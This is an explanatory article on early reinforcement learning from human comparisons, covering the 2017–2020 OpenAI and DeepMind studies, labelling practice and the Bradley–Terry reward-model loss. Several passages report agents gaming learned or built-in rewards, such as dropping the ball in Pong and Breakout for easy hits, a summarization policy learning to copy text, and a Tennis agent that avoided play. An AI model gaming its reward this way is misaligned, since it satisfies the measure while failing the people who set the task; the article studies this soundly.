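# Early deep reinforcement learning from human comparisons, 2017 to 2020

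## Why researchers trained agents on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human comparisons is a way to train a computer program on a task when nobody can write a formula for how well the program is doing. People look at two samples of the program's behaviour and pick the better one. A neural network learns to predict their picks, and the program trains on those predictions. Researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method for large neural networks in four studies between 2017 and 2020, first with simulated robots and video games, then with written text.

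### Reinforcement learning in one Atari game

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a score. In Seaquest, a game for the Atari 2600 console, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, picks up divers and must surface before the air runs out. The program that plays is the *agent*. At each step it receives an *observation*, the picture on the screen, and takes an *action*, one of the 18 moves possible with the console's joystick and single button. The *policy* is the network that takes in the pictures and chooses the action. The agent also receives a *reward*, a number that is usually the points it has just gained. An *episode* is one complete game.

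Training starts from a policy with random settings, which plays about as well as one would expect. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network, over and over, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. "Led to" covers more than the next instant. The agent tries to maximize the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now and γ, the discount factor, is a little below 1. The Atari agents of the 2017 study acted fifteen times a second with γ = 0.99, so a point seven seconds away counted for a bit over a third of a point right now. Seaquest needs that patience, since a dive for a swimmer is only worth it if the submarine gets back up in time.

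### Where the reward comes from

Seaquest's scoring already provides a reward, but most tasks come without one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the first of the four studies, gives the example of a robot that should clean a table. Its reward has to be calculated from sensor data, such as camera pixels and joint angles, and has to be high when the table is getting cleaner and low when it isn't. It is far from clear how to write that calculation, and the obvious shortcuts work badly. For example, a robot rewarded for every object that leaves the tabletop can earn the maximum reward by sweeping the plates onto the floor.

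Even a proper game score can reward the wrong thing. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, ran simple learning agents on 55 Atari games. In Tennis, the policy that did best never lost a point because it did not play.

Anyone can recognize a backflip at a glance, but writing a reward for one by hand can take a lot of adjustment. OpenAI staff wrote one for a simulated one-legged robot, multiplying the speed of backward rotation by (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed). According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing the reward took two hours, and the robot did flip, though not very elegantly.

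In principle, a person could reward the agent directly, but training requires too many rewards for this to be practical. Each Atari run in the 2017 study lasted 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play at fifteen steps a second. To train one agent on one game, a person would have to give fifteen scores a second for 23 forty-hour weeks.

A person could also show the agent what to do. The agent can copy the demonstration (imitation learning) or infer a reward that would explain it (inverse reinforcement learning). Both methods need someone who can perform the task, and few people can steer a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like their own. An agent that only imitates also cannot get much better than its teacher, as Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) noted in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the second of the four studies.

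### Learning the reward from a few judgements

Christiano and colleagues had people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour and trained a second neural network to score the rest. A person, the *labeler*, watches two video *clips* of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better; this answer is a *comparison*. The second network, the *reward model*, learns to give higher scores to the behaviour that people prefer. Its scores serve as the reward at each of the 50 million steps, and the agent trains on them with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. People judge less than 1% of what the agent does, and they only have to recognize good behaviour, which is much easier than performing it or putting it into a formula. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes the design as separating learning the goal from learning how to achieve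 it. However, the agent trains almost entirely on predictions of what a person would have said, and those predictions can be wrong for kinds of behaviour that no person has judged.

### Two simulators and a language model

The robot tasks run in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. Typical tasks are making a legged figure run to the right and keeping a pendulum upright. The company Roboti developed MuJoCo, and DeepMind bought the software in 2021 and released its source code in 2022, according to DeepMind's *Overview*.

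The Arcade Learning Environment runs Atari 2600 games in an emulator and presents each one as a reinforcement learning problem, in which the agent observes the screen and receives changes in score as reward. Bellemare and colleagues built it so that researchers could test one algorithm on dozens of varied games that other people had designed for other purposes. The emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the real console. Agents can therefore gather experience quickly, so it is the labeler's time that researchers need to save.

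Both simulators come with a ready-made score for every task, the *true reward*. The method is meant for tasks without such a score, but testing it on tasks that have one let the researchers hide the true reward from the agent during training and then use it to grade the result. They could also generate *synthetic labels* by having a program with access to the true reward answer the comparisons instead of a person.

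A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or part of one, from the text so far. It writes by adding one predicted token after another. The 2019 and 2020 studies used such a model as the starting policy. The observation was the text so far, each action added a token, and an episode was one finished text. These studies had no built-in score for how good a summary was.

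### Learning from human judgement before 2017

The basic approach predates 2017. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) described TAMER, a system in which a person watches the agent and presses one key for good and another for bad. A linear model (a weighted sum of features of the situation and the action) learns to predict the key presses. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted approval, without adding up future approval the way an ordinary agent adds up future reward. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer already considers the action's consequences when pressing the key, so the agent need not work them out.

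TAMER, which trains agents using feedback that people give by pressing keys, was tested on two tasks. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to judge single actions, so the program spread the credit for each key press over what had happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. Tetris was slow enough for people to judge each move. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best existing methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games and learned nothing in the first hundred or more. TAMER agents learned quickly but reached a much lower level of play, so the method suited tasks that an agent can learn while a person watches. It was less suited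 to an Atari game that takes hundreds of hours of play to learn.

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used comparisons instead of key presses. The system shows an expert two short runs that begin in the same state, and the expert says which is closer to the desired behaviour. The method assumes that the expert has an ideal policy in mind and tends to prefer the run that deviates less from it. After each answer, the system updates a probability distribution over what that policy might be, and at the end it uses the most probable candidate it has found. The method uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning.

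Choosing the questions carefully made a big difference on some tasks. In Mountain Car, 50 well-chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 500 random ones, though careful choice hardly helped in balancing a bicycle. All four tasks were small, with states described by only two or four numbers. The expert was a program that compared each run with a known target policy, as the model assumed an expert would, so it remained unclear whether the method would work with real people.

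The 2017 algorithm's closest predecessors appear in two papers by a group in France. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wrote *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind, where a person can tell whether the swarm is behaving well but cannot say what reward any single robot should get. In each round, the agent demonstrates one run, and the expert says whether it beats the best run so far. The agent then updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and looks for a new policy worth showing. The estimate is linear and scores each run as a weighted sum of the fractions of time the robot spent in various typical states of its sensors and motors.

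The researchers tested this method on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the agent picks drug doses over twelve months. A program again provided the rankings. After about fifteen rounds, the method performed as well as inverse reinforcement learning, even though inverse reinforcement learning started with an expert demonstration.

In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues added an allowance for user mistakes. Their system needed two rounds on average to balance a pole on a moving cart, about 15 to ride a bicycle, and 24 to get a small humanoid robot to a target pose in the harder of two versions. They also found that, in a simple grid world, a simulated user made more errors when the system underestimated the user's competence. They suggest that such a system learns more slowly and keeps showing poor demonstrations, which are harder to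 tell apart.

### What changed in 2017

Christiano and colleagues describe both papers by the French group as covering small discrete worlds or continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom, where the reward is linear in hand-coded features. This is slightly unfair to APRIL, which got its features by automatically clustering the robot's sensor readings. It better fits the 2014 cart-and-pole task, which used nine fixed features. Still, the 2017 work was larger in scale, with robots that had up to dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games for which nobody supplied features, only the screen.

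Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, with a training procedure designed to handle them. Playing, labelling and fitting the reward model happened at the same time, and the reward was an average over several separately trained networks. They also dropped Wilson and colleagues' requirement that both clips begin in the same state, because meeting it requires a simulator that can start from any state. Their comparisons came from real people, mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm.

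Comparing clips instead of whole runs was the important change for saving human time. A single demonstration in the 2014 paper could last 3,000 steps for the cart and pole and up to 30,000 for the bicycle. One judgment of a run that long gives little information about which parts were good, and Akrour and colleagues had noted in 2012 that an expert may dislike a run because of some fragment of it. With clips, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the French group while using, by their own estimate, less than ten times as much human time. The time estimate can only be rough, because programs did the ranking in all of the 2012 tests and much of the 2014 work, so the French group's work involved little human time to measure.

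### The four studies

OpenAI and DeepMind ran the first two studies together. OpenAI ran the other two, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020).

Researchers used several learning algorithms. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjust the policy directly, making actions that turned out well more likely. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD) trains a network, starting with recorded human play, to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The table lists the number of comparisons per task or game, and the 2018 figure is for the largest of four labelling schedules.

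| Study | Year | Task | Kind of comparison | Number of comparisons | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Eight simulated robot tasks, seven Atari games | Better of two clips | 700 (robots), 5,500 (Atari) | TRPO (robots), A2C (Atari) |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 2018 | Nine Atari games, with human demonstrations | Better of two clips, mostly synthetic labels | 6,800 | DQfD |
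| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Continuing text in a given style; summarizing | Best of four texts | About 5,000 (style), 60,000 (summaries) | PPO |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Summarizing Reddit posts | Better of two summaries | About 65,000 | PPO |

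## Asking people which of two behaviours is better

Labelers in the 2017 study saw two clips side by side on a web page. They pressed the left or right arrow key to pick a clip, the up arrow for "tie", or the down arrow for "can't tell". Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the "can't tell" answers. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average, and each compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task.

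Ties are worth keeping because they show that two clips deserve about the same score, but they become a problem when points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two of the games that Ibarz and colleagues added in 2018, many pairs consist of clips in which the player scores no points. A program that labels by game score has to label these pairs as ties, so the reward model gets fewer informative answers.

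### Clip length

The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, and the Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds, or 25 of the agent's steps. People needed a while to work out what was happening in very short clips, so shortening them further saved little time. With longer clips, the time per answer grew roughly in line with clip length. Christiano and colleagues tried to pick the shortest length at which this was true. They also found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame.

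"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) tested the shortest possible clip, a single frame, on the robot tasks, using 700 comparisons per run labelled by a program. Agents trained on single frames did much worse than agents trained on the same number of clip comparisons, and would have needed significantly more comparisons to catch up. Since a program gave the answers, the gap can't be due to people finding still pictures confusing. The researchers didn't run this test on Atari, where the reward model needs several consecutive frames as input.

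Some tasks may have needed longer clips. In Q\*bert, where the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of this game were too confusing to judge.

### Written instructions

The general rule for contractors was to pick the clip in which better things happened, judging only what they could see in it. In Atari games, they were to ignore whether one agent had more lives or had reached a later level. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat that as average play, but a death during the clip was definitely bad. Contractors labeling Atari clips also had to play the game for five minutes first, because it is hard to tell what a game is about from such short clips.

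The study gives no reason for judging only visible events, but the rule suits the reward model, which scores each moment from the last few frames and so can't learn much from praise or blame for earlier events. The rule also helps when clips start in different states, because a labeler might otherwise prefer whichever agent was already ahead.

The guidance for robots was more detailed. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and height broke ties. For Ant, which has several legs, standing upright came first and speed second. For Reacher, an arm that should stay close to a red dot, staying at a medium distance throughout the clip was better than being near for a while and far for a while.

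This is a fair amount of hand-written guidance for a method meant to avoid a hand-written reward, but "standing upright" is much easier to write in English than as a formula over joint angles. On Ant, the instruction also worked better than the similar bonus in the benchmark's own reward.

Later research suggests that such wording can change the answers. Reward model training usually assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, but people may instead judge how well the agent is acting given its situation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a driving task in which each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. Over a short clip, a car that detours to collect coins can have a higher total than a car heading straight for the goal, even though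 the second car is driving better.

Training people to judge in one of these ways brought their answers close to it, but the training didn't always carry over to a new task, possibly because applying it there was too tiring. Rewording the question also helped, though the effect was clear only for some ways of judging and in some settings. By this account, the 2017 instruction to consider only visible events was an early attempt to get people to judge by total reward.

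### Hiding the score and the end of the game

Atari games display the score on the screen. A network that learned to read it could work out the reward without learning anything else about the game, so Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all seven games. They also covered the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game.

The end of an episode can also give an agent information about the task, even if the agent never receives a reward. A robot's episode normally ends when the robot falls over, and an Atari game ends when the player runs out of lives. The researchers therefore hid the endings of Atari games, so the agent experienced one continuous episode even though the game still restarted. On the robot tasks, they replaced the ending with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from comparisons. They also removed the benchmark's penalty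 for large motor forces, because a person watching a video can't see forces.

These changes made the experiments a cleaner test of learning from comparisons, but they also changed the games. In the 2018 experiments, the Seaquest agents never learned to surface for air. The program that produced synthetic labels counted the end of a game as a small penalty, but an agent that stayed underwater gained more from the extra time to shoot than it lost to the penalty.

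### Comparisons instead of scores

A comparison shows which clip is better but not by how much. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, comparing a clip worth 10 points with one worth 11 produces the same answer as comparing it with one worth 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include pairs that involve rewards in between. A numerical score for each clip would avoid this problem.

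Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than scores, especially on the robot tasks. To find out how the choice affected learning, they also trained the reward model to predict each clip's exact total reward, which a program supplied. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied a lot. This variation makes totals hard to predict, while a comparison only requires knowing which total is larger. On Atari, the researchers had limited each reward to the range from −1 to 1, which mostly removed this difficulty. The two formats gave quite different results on individual games, but neither was consistently better.

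Scores from people have further problems. In an early version of the 2019 study, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to rate each text from 1 to 10. Good labelers often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to adjust the ratings to make them comparable. Ratings also drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing quality of the texts. Weak labelers were hard to detect, because if most texts get a 7 or an 8, someone who enters 7s and 8s without reading can look reliable.

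### Comparing texts

Ziegler and colleagues settled on showing labelers four texts and asking them to choose the best one. For the style tasks, labelers read a passage from a book and chose the happiest, or the most vividly descriptive, of four continuations. For summarization, they read a news article or a Reddit post and chose the best of four summaries. The Reddit posts came from a collection called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), in which people had summarized their own posts. Reading a post takes time, so it makes sense to have labelers compare more than two summaries of it.

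The researchers gave labelers only a few lines of instructions. These described a good summary as one that is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, while a bad one includes information that isn't in the text. Labelers also learned from examples that the researchers had answered, about 50 for the style tasks.

The data-labelling company Scale AI handled recruitment and quality control. A few trusted labellers first answered many questions, and the ones they agreed on became test questions. Scale mixed these into the work of its freelancers and removed people who did badly on them.

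This system had two weaknesses. The test questions used texts from the original language model, so they looked less and less like the real questions as the policy changed. Answers also went into training so quickly that the reward model might already have learned from a poor labeler's answers by the time Scale identified that person. Some labelers seem to have checked mainly whether a summary copied the source, which is quick, and the policy learned to copy.

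In the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues took much more care over the labelling. Labellers first read two summaries without the post and wrote down what they took each one to mean, which revealed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story could easily miss. They then compared the summaries, rating on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better than the other. The researchers trained the reward model only on which summary was preferred, and used the confidence ratings to pick out more reliable answers for testing it.

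The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose, brevity and matching style. There was no fixed rule for trading them off, and labelers were expected to learn to do this through practice. It could be hard, as with one post whose writer is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without a mother and has trouble organizing the bridal party. One summary covers both worries but wrongly says the writer has doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but mentions only the fear of crying and offending the future mother-in-law. Four labelers preferred the first summary and three the second.

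### Recruiting and training labelers

Before writing the instructions, the 2020 researchers made many comparisons themselves, hired a few people to do the same, and discussed the disagreements. They then recruited a larger group through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. In paid training, new labellers compared pairs of summaries and, for some pairs, immediately learned which one the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

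Afterwards, labelers could still ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements on a video call. They earned an hourly wage regardless of how many pairs they completed. About 10 to 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare labelers, and the researchers dismissed the weakest.

The team also checked whether people's standards shifted over time. Most batches included pairs with one summary from the supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, and one by the Reddit user. The share of answers favouring each stayed about the same, which suggests that the drift seen with 1 to 10 ratings wasn't a serious problem here.

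### Mistakes and disagreements

Atari games have a true reward, so Ibarz and colleagues could check human labelers' answers against it. They found that the labelers made mistakes 5 to 10% of the time. They then added random mistakes to synthetic labels to test the effect. At a rate of 5 to 10%, mistakes made little difference in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

Human labels did worse than synthetic ones partly because labelers made random mistakes, and partly because they sometimes had a different goal from the game's designers. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes did better by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. This reading of the task is understandable, since the 2017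 instructions for Breakout had put hitting the ball with the paddle first.

Summaries have no true reward, so the researchers measured how often two people made the same choice.

| Who chose | 2019, sentiment (best of four) | 2019, TL;DR (best of four) | 2020, TL;DR (better of two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people guessing at random | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% | 72% |
| A labeler and a researcher | 44% | 38% | 77% |
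| Two researchers | 62% | 61% | 73% |

The 2019 figures come from an appendix, which has a fuller breakdown than the main text. The main text gives 38% and 46% as agreement between labelers and researchers. The 2020 figures of 77% and 73% cover pairs of summaries from one supervised baseline, while the 72% covers the whole training set.

The table's labeler agreement rates of 46% and 72% are not directly comparable, because two people guessing among four options agree a quarter of the time, and with two options they agree half the time. The 2020 figures also leave out pairs on which someone had no preference, which probably raises them.

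Measuring how far each figure lies between chance and perfect agreement roughly corrects for guessing. For TL;DR in 2019, agreement between labelers and researchers was 17% of the way from chance to perfect, since (38 − 25) / (100 − 25) is about 0.17. In 2020, it was 54%. For pairs of researchers, it was 48% in 2019 and 46% in 2020. The task was therefore probably about as ambiguous as before, while the labelers' choices matched the researchers' more closely. The 2019 estimates have a margin of about five points either way, which is too small to explain the labelers' improvement.

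Careful people often disagree about which of two summaries is better. In 2020, researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, and agreement rose to about 95% on pairs they had discussed. Comparisons also seem to get harder as the policy improves. Two labelers agreed on 71% of pairs from the larger supervised baseline, but only 60% (plus or minus six points) of pairs from the policy trained on human comparisons.

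Ziegler and colleagues suggested that labelers could describe a problem with a summary or suggest a correction instead of choosing the best summary. Two people who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that both flaws are real.

### Whether more agreement gives a better reward model

Asking several people about each pair can make the answers more reliable. In the 2020 data, taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues still collected only one answer for most pairs, because they preferred to use the same effort to compare more pairs.

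Low-confidence answers were less useful for training the reward model than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the labelers who agreed least with the others didn't help either.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied this using pairs from the same data that several people had compared. They trained four reward models, each on a different set of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture, and a random sample. The mixed set produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the worst.

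Their explanation is that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, and a reward model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. For example, labelers split 11 to 11 on one pair in the data and 22 to 0 on another. Learning to pick the better summary in the second pair may not help a model much when comparing two decent summaries.

The evidence against low-agreement data is stronger than the evidence for a deliberate mixture, since the random set was quite similar to the mixed one. Gooding and Mansoor also trained policies on their reward models, and the mixed set again did best. However, they graded the summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues had found that ROUGE scores matched labelers' judgments only about half the time on summaries from their trained policy, which is no better than guessing.

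*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports large improvements in reward models when people verify the labels and follow clear rules. Labels can be verified without discarding every pair that people disagree about, so difficult pairs can stay in the dataset. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) preserves the disagreement itself by using datasets with several answers per pair and training on the share of people who chose each text.

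Labelers' answers can also differ for reasons other than taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers reflect the wording of the question, different readings of the criteria or chance, although choices between clearly better and worse texts are probably stable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that changes in a labeler's state during the work may systematically distort their answers. If many labelers shift in the same direction, a majority vote won't remove the error.

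Selecting labelers for their agreement with researchers also assumes that the researchers' judgments are the right standard. Stiennon and colleagues considered this reasonable for summaries, where it is fairly clear what counts as good. For tasks on which people disagree about what a model should do, they thought researchers' judgments were probably the wrong standard, and recommended hiring labelers from the groups the model would affect. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued to select labelers for their agreement with researchers for InstructGPT, its 2022 model for following instructions, using a soft cut-off of 75%.

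## Turning comparisons into a reward function

A learning algorithm needs a reward for every step of play, but labelers only say which of two clips is better. Christiano and colleagues derived rewards from these comparisons using a formula for how people choose. The reward model, a neural network, assigns a reward to each step, and these add up to a total for the clip. The formula turns the totals of two clips into the probability that a person will prefer one to the other. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the labelers' answers as closely as possible.

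### Predicting a choice from two totals

Let R₁ be the sum of the rewards that the model predicts for the steps of clip 1, and R₂ the same sum for clip 2. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)), so only the difference between the totals matters. The probability is 50% when the totals are equal, 73% when R₁ is higher by 1, and 88% when R₁ is higher by 2. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

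The formula assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward and make more mistakes when two totals are close. It also gives every reward in a clip equal weight, though Christiano and colleagues noted that they could have given later rewards less.

People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Under the plain formula, such a mistake becomes almost impossible once the totals are far apart. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that labelers answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers land on clip 1, so the probability becomes

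0.9P + 0.05

which always stays between 5% and 95%. It implies that labelers get about 5% of obvious pairs wrong, at the low end of the error rates that Ibarz and colleagues later measured.

### Fitting the rewards to the answers

The reward model trains on the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −(μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P))

where P now includes the correction and the logarithm is natural. If the person picked clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person picked clip 2, it is the other way round, and for a tie both are ½. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the answer that the person actually chose.

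Suppose the model gives clip 1 a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1. Then P is 0.731, or 0.708 after the correction. The loss is −log 0.708 = 0.35 if the person picks clip 1 and −log 0.292 = 1.23 if they pick clip 2. Training changes the network slightly to lower the loss. The table shows how strongly each answer pushes the two totals (the slope of the loss with its sign reversed).

| Person's answer | Loss | Push on R₁ | Push on R₂ |
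|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 0.35 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Clip 2 | 1.23 | −0.61 | +0.61 |
| Tie | 0.79 | −0.18 | +0.18 |

When a person's answer agrees with the reward model's prediction, training slightly widens the gap between the two predicted reward totals. When the answer contradicts the prediction, training shifts the totals in the opposite direction, more than twice as strongly. A tie moves them closer together.

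Because a clip's total reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, a comparison adjusts every step's reward equally. If a person prefers a Seaquest clip because the submarine hits a fish, the comparison raises the reward for the hit, but also for the steps in which the submarine drifts through empty water. Drifting also appears in losing clips, and those comparisons lower its reward. Over thousands of comparisons, the increases and decreases for drifting largely cancel, while the reward for the hit remains.

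The correction matters most when the model is already confident. If R₁ is 10 higher than R₂ and the person picks clip 2, the plain formula gives a loss of 10 and a gradient magnitude of almost 1. With the correction, the loss is 3 and the gradient magnitude is less than 0.001, so an accidental choice barely changes the model. The drawback is that a correct choice has just as little effect when the model is confidently wrong.

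The loss on a tie can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69, so a reward model's lowest possible loss depends on how many ties there are. Ibarz and colleagues compared the loss with this minimum to check how well their reward models fitted the synthetic labels. The loss was fairly close to the minimum in four games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and 50 to 100% above it in games such as Hero and Seaquest.

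A reward model can fit the labels poorly and still provide a useful reward. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times the floor, yet the agent learned to play well. Enduro awards points continuously according to the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a point, and the program labels one as better. The reward model missed many of these tiny differences but learned that crashes are bad.

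### Small networks and few answers

For the robot tasks, the reward model was a network with two layers of 64 units that took in the observation and the action. The benchmark's rewards for these tasks are quadratic formulas, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a simpler model would have been enough to learn them. They used a network so that the method would also work for tasks with more complicated rewards.

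The Atari reward model took the same input as the policy, the last four frames shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Four convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, fed a layer of 64 units and then a single output. These sizes imply fewer than 250,000 parameters, which is very small for a neural network.

Even a small network can memorize a few thousand answers instead of learning what makes a clip good. To reduce this *overfitting*, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three networks, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. They normalized each network's output and used the average as the reward, so an error that only one network makes has less effect. They also used disagreement among the networks to choose which clips to show people.

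For each network, they held out 1/e of the data, or about 37%, to measure overfitting. This fraction probably comes from the sampling, since drawing with replacement misses about 1/e of the items on average. The program increased a penalty on large weights (L2 regularization) if the held-out loss was more than 1.5 times the training loss, and reduced it if the held-out loss was less than 1.1 times the training loss. On Atari, they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

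Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because it slowed down training and choosing clips by its disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. They added random noise to the pixels and a penalty on large predicted rewards. They still held out 1/e of the data, which is a lot to lose when there is only one network to train. In their largest runs, about 2,500 of the 6,800 labels would have served only to set the penalty on large weights.

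The researchers also rescaled the rewards before the agent trained on them, to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it can disrupt a learning algorithm whose settings suit rewards of a certain size. A standard deviation of 0.05 let Christiano and colleagues keep the settings that worked for the real game score. Ibarz and colleagues chose the same value by experiment and found it important for stable training.

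### Scoring whole texts

In the text studies, the reward model gives one score to a finished text, so there is nothing to add up. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers choose the best of four texts and extended the formula to match. If the person chooses text b, the loss is

loss = −log( exp(r_b) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)) )

where r is a text's score. (The paper leaves out the minus sign, evidently by mistake.) The fraction inside the logarithm is a *softmax*, and with only two texts it is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Suppose the four scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The text with a score of 2 then has a 53% chance of being the choice, and if the person does choose it, the loss is 0.63. Training raises its score and lowers the other three, with the largest reductions for the texts that the model had rated highest. The answer says nothing about how the three rejected texts compare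 with one another.

Stiennon and colleagues went back to pairs, with the loss

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. This is also Bradley–Terry, written in terms of the difference. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the higher-scoring summary. Neither text study's loss includes the correction for random answers.

A text reward model has to understand language, which it can't learn from the comparisons alone. A choice among four texts carries at most two bits of information, so the 60,000 answers collected for summarization in 2019 contain at most 15 kilobytes. Ziegler and colleagues therefore started with a copy of the language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and added a new final layer that turns its representation of the text into a score. They trained on each comparison only once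 to avoid overfitting. Stiennon and colleagues added the same kind of layer to their supervised baseline, which had already learned to summarize Reddit posts.

Starting the reward model from already trained weights helped much less on Atari. Ibarz and colleagues used layers from a network trained to recognize photographs, which made learning slightly more efficient in a few games. Copying weights from the policy into the reward model made training unstable.

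Text scores also need a fixed zero point. Ziegler and colleagues set the average score of the original language model's texts to 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same for the human-written reference summaries. The zero point matters when researchers set some scores by hand. For example, Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to summaries without a line break near the end, which is a penalty only if ordinary summaries score higher.

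### What comparisons cannot settle

Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predictions, as long as the clips are equally long. With 25 steps per clip, adding 1 to every reward raises both totals by 25 and leaves the difference unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't show whether an uneventful step is worth 1, 0 or −1.

This is a serious problem if the agent can end the episode. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a grid world in which each step costs one point until the agent reaches the goal. If each step earned a point instead, the best policy would be never to reach the goal, but people's predicted choices between clips would be the same. In the researchers' tests on tasks like this, the standard formula performed very badly until they added a fix.

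Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the ends of episodes, so the agent collects the constant whatever it does. The constant is harmless for texts too, since every finished text gets exactly one score. However, labelers only compare texts written for the same post, so the comparisons don't determine whether a good summary of one post deserves a higher score than a good summary of another. This doesn't affect which summary is best for each post.

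Comparisons also give little information about the size of a difference, since a 10-point clip gets the same label against an 11-point clip as against a 100-point one. Clips with scores in between can help. If a 50-point clip beats the 11-point clip and loses to the 100-point one, the model has to fit those comparisons too, which pushes its estimates for the 10-point and 100-point clips further apart. Ibarz and colleagues found that the synthetic labels in Seaquest failed to convey how many more points the game gives for bringing a full load of divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

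The sizes of rewards matter when the outcome of an action depends on chance. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some other amount. Someone who compares the outcomes without mistakes will rank the win first and the loss last whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is only worth taking if the win is worth more than 10.

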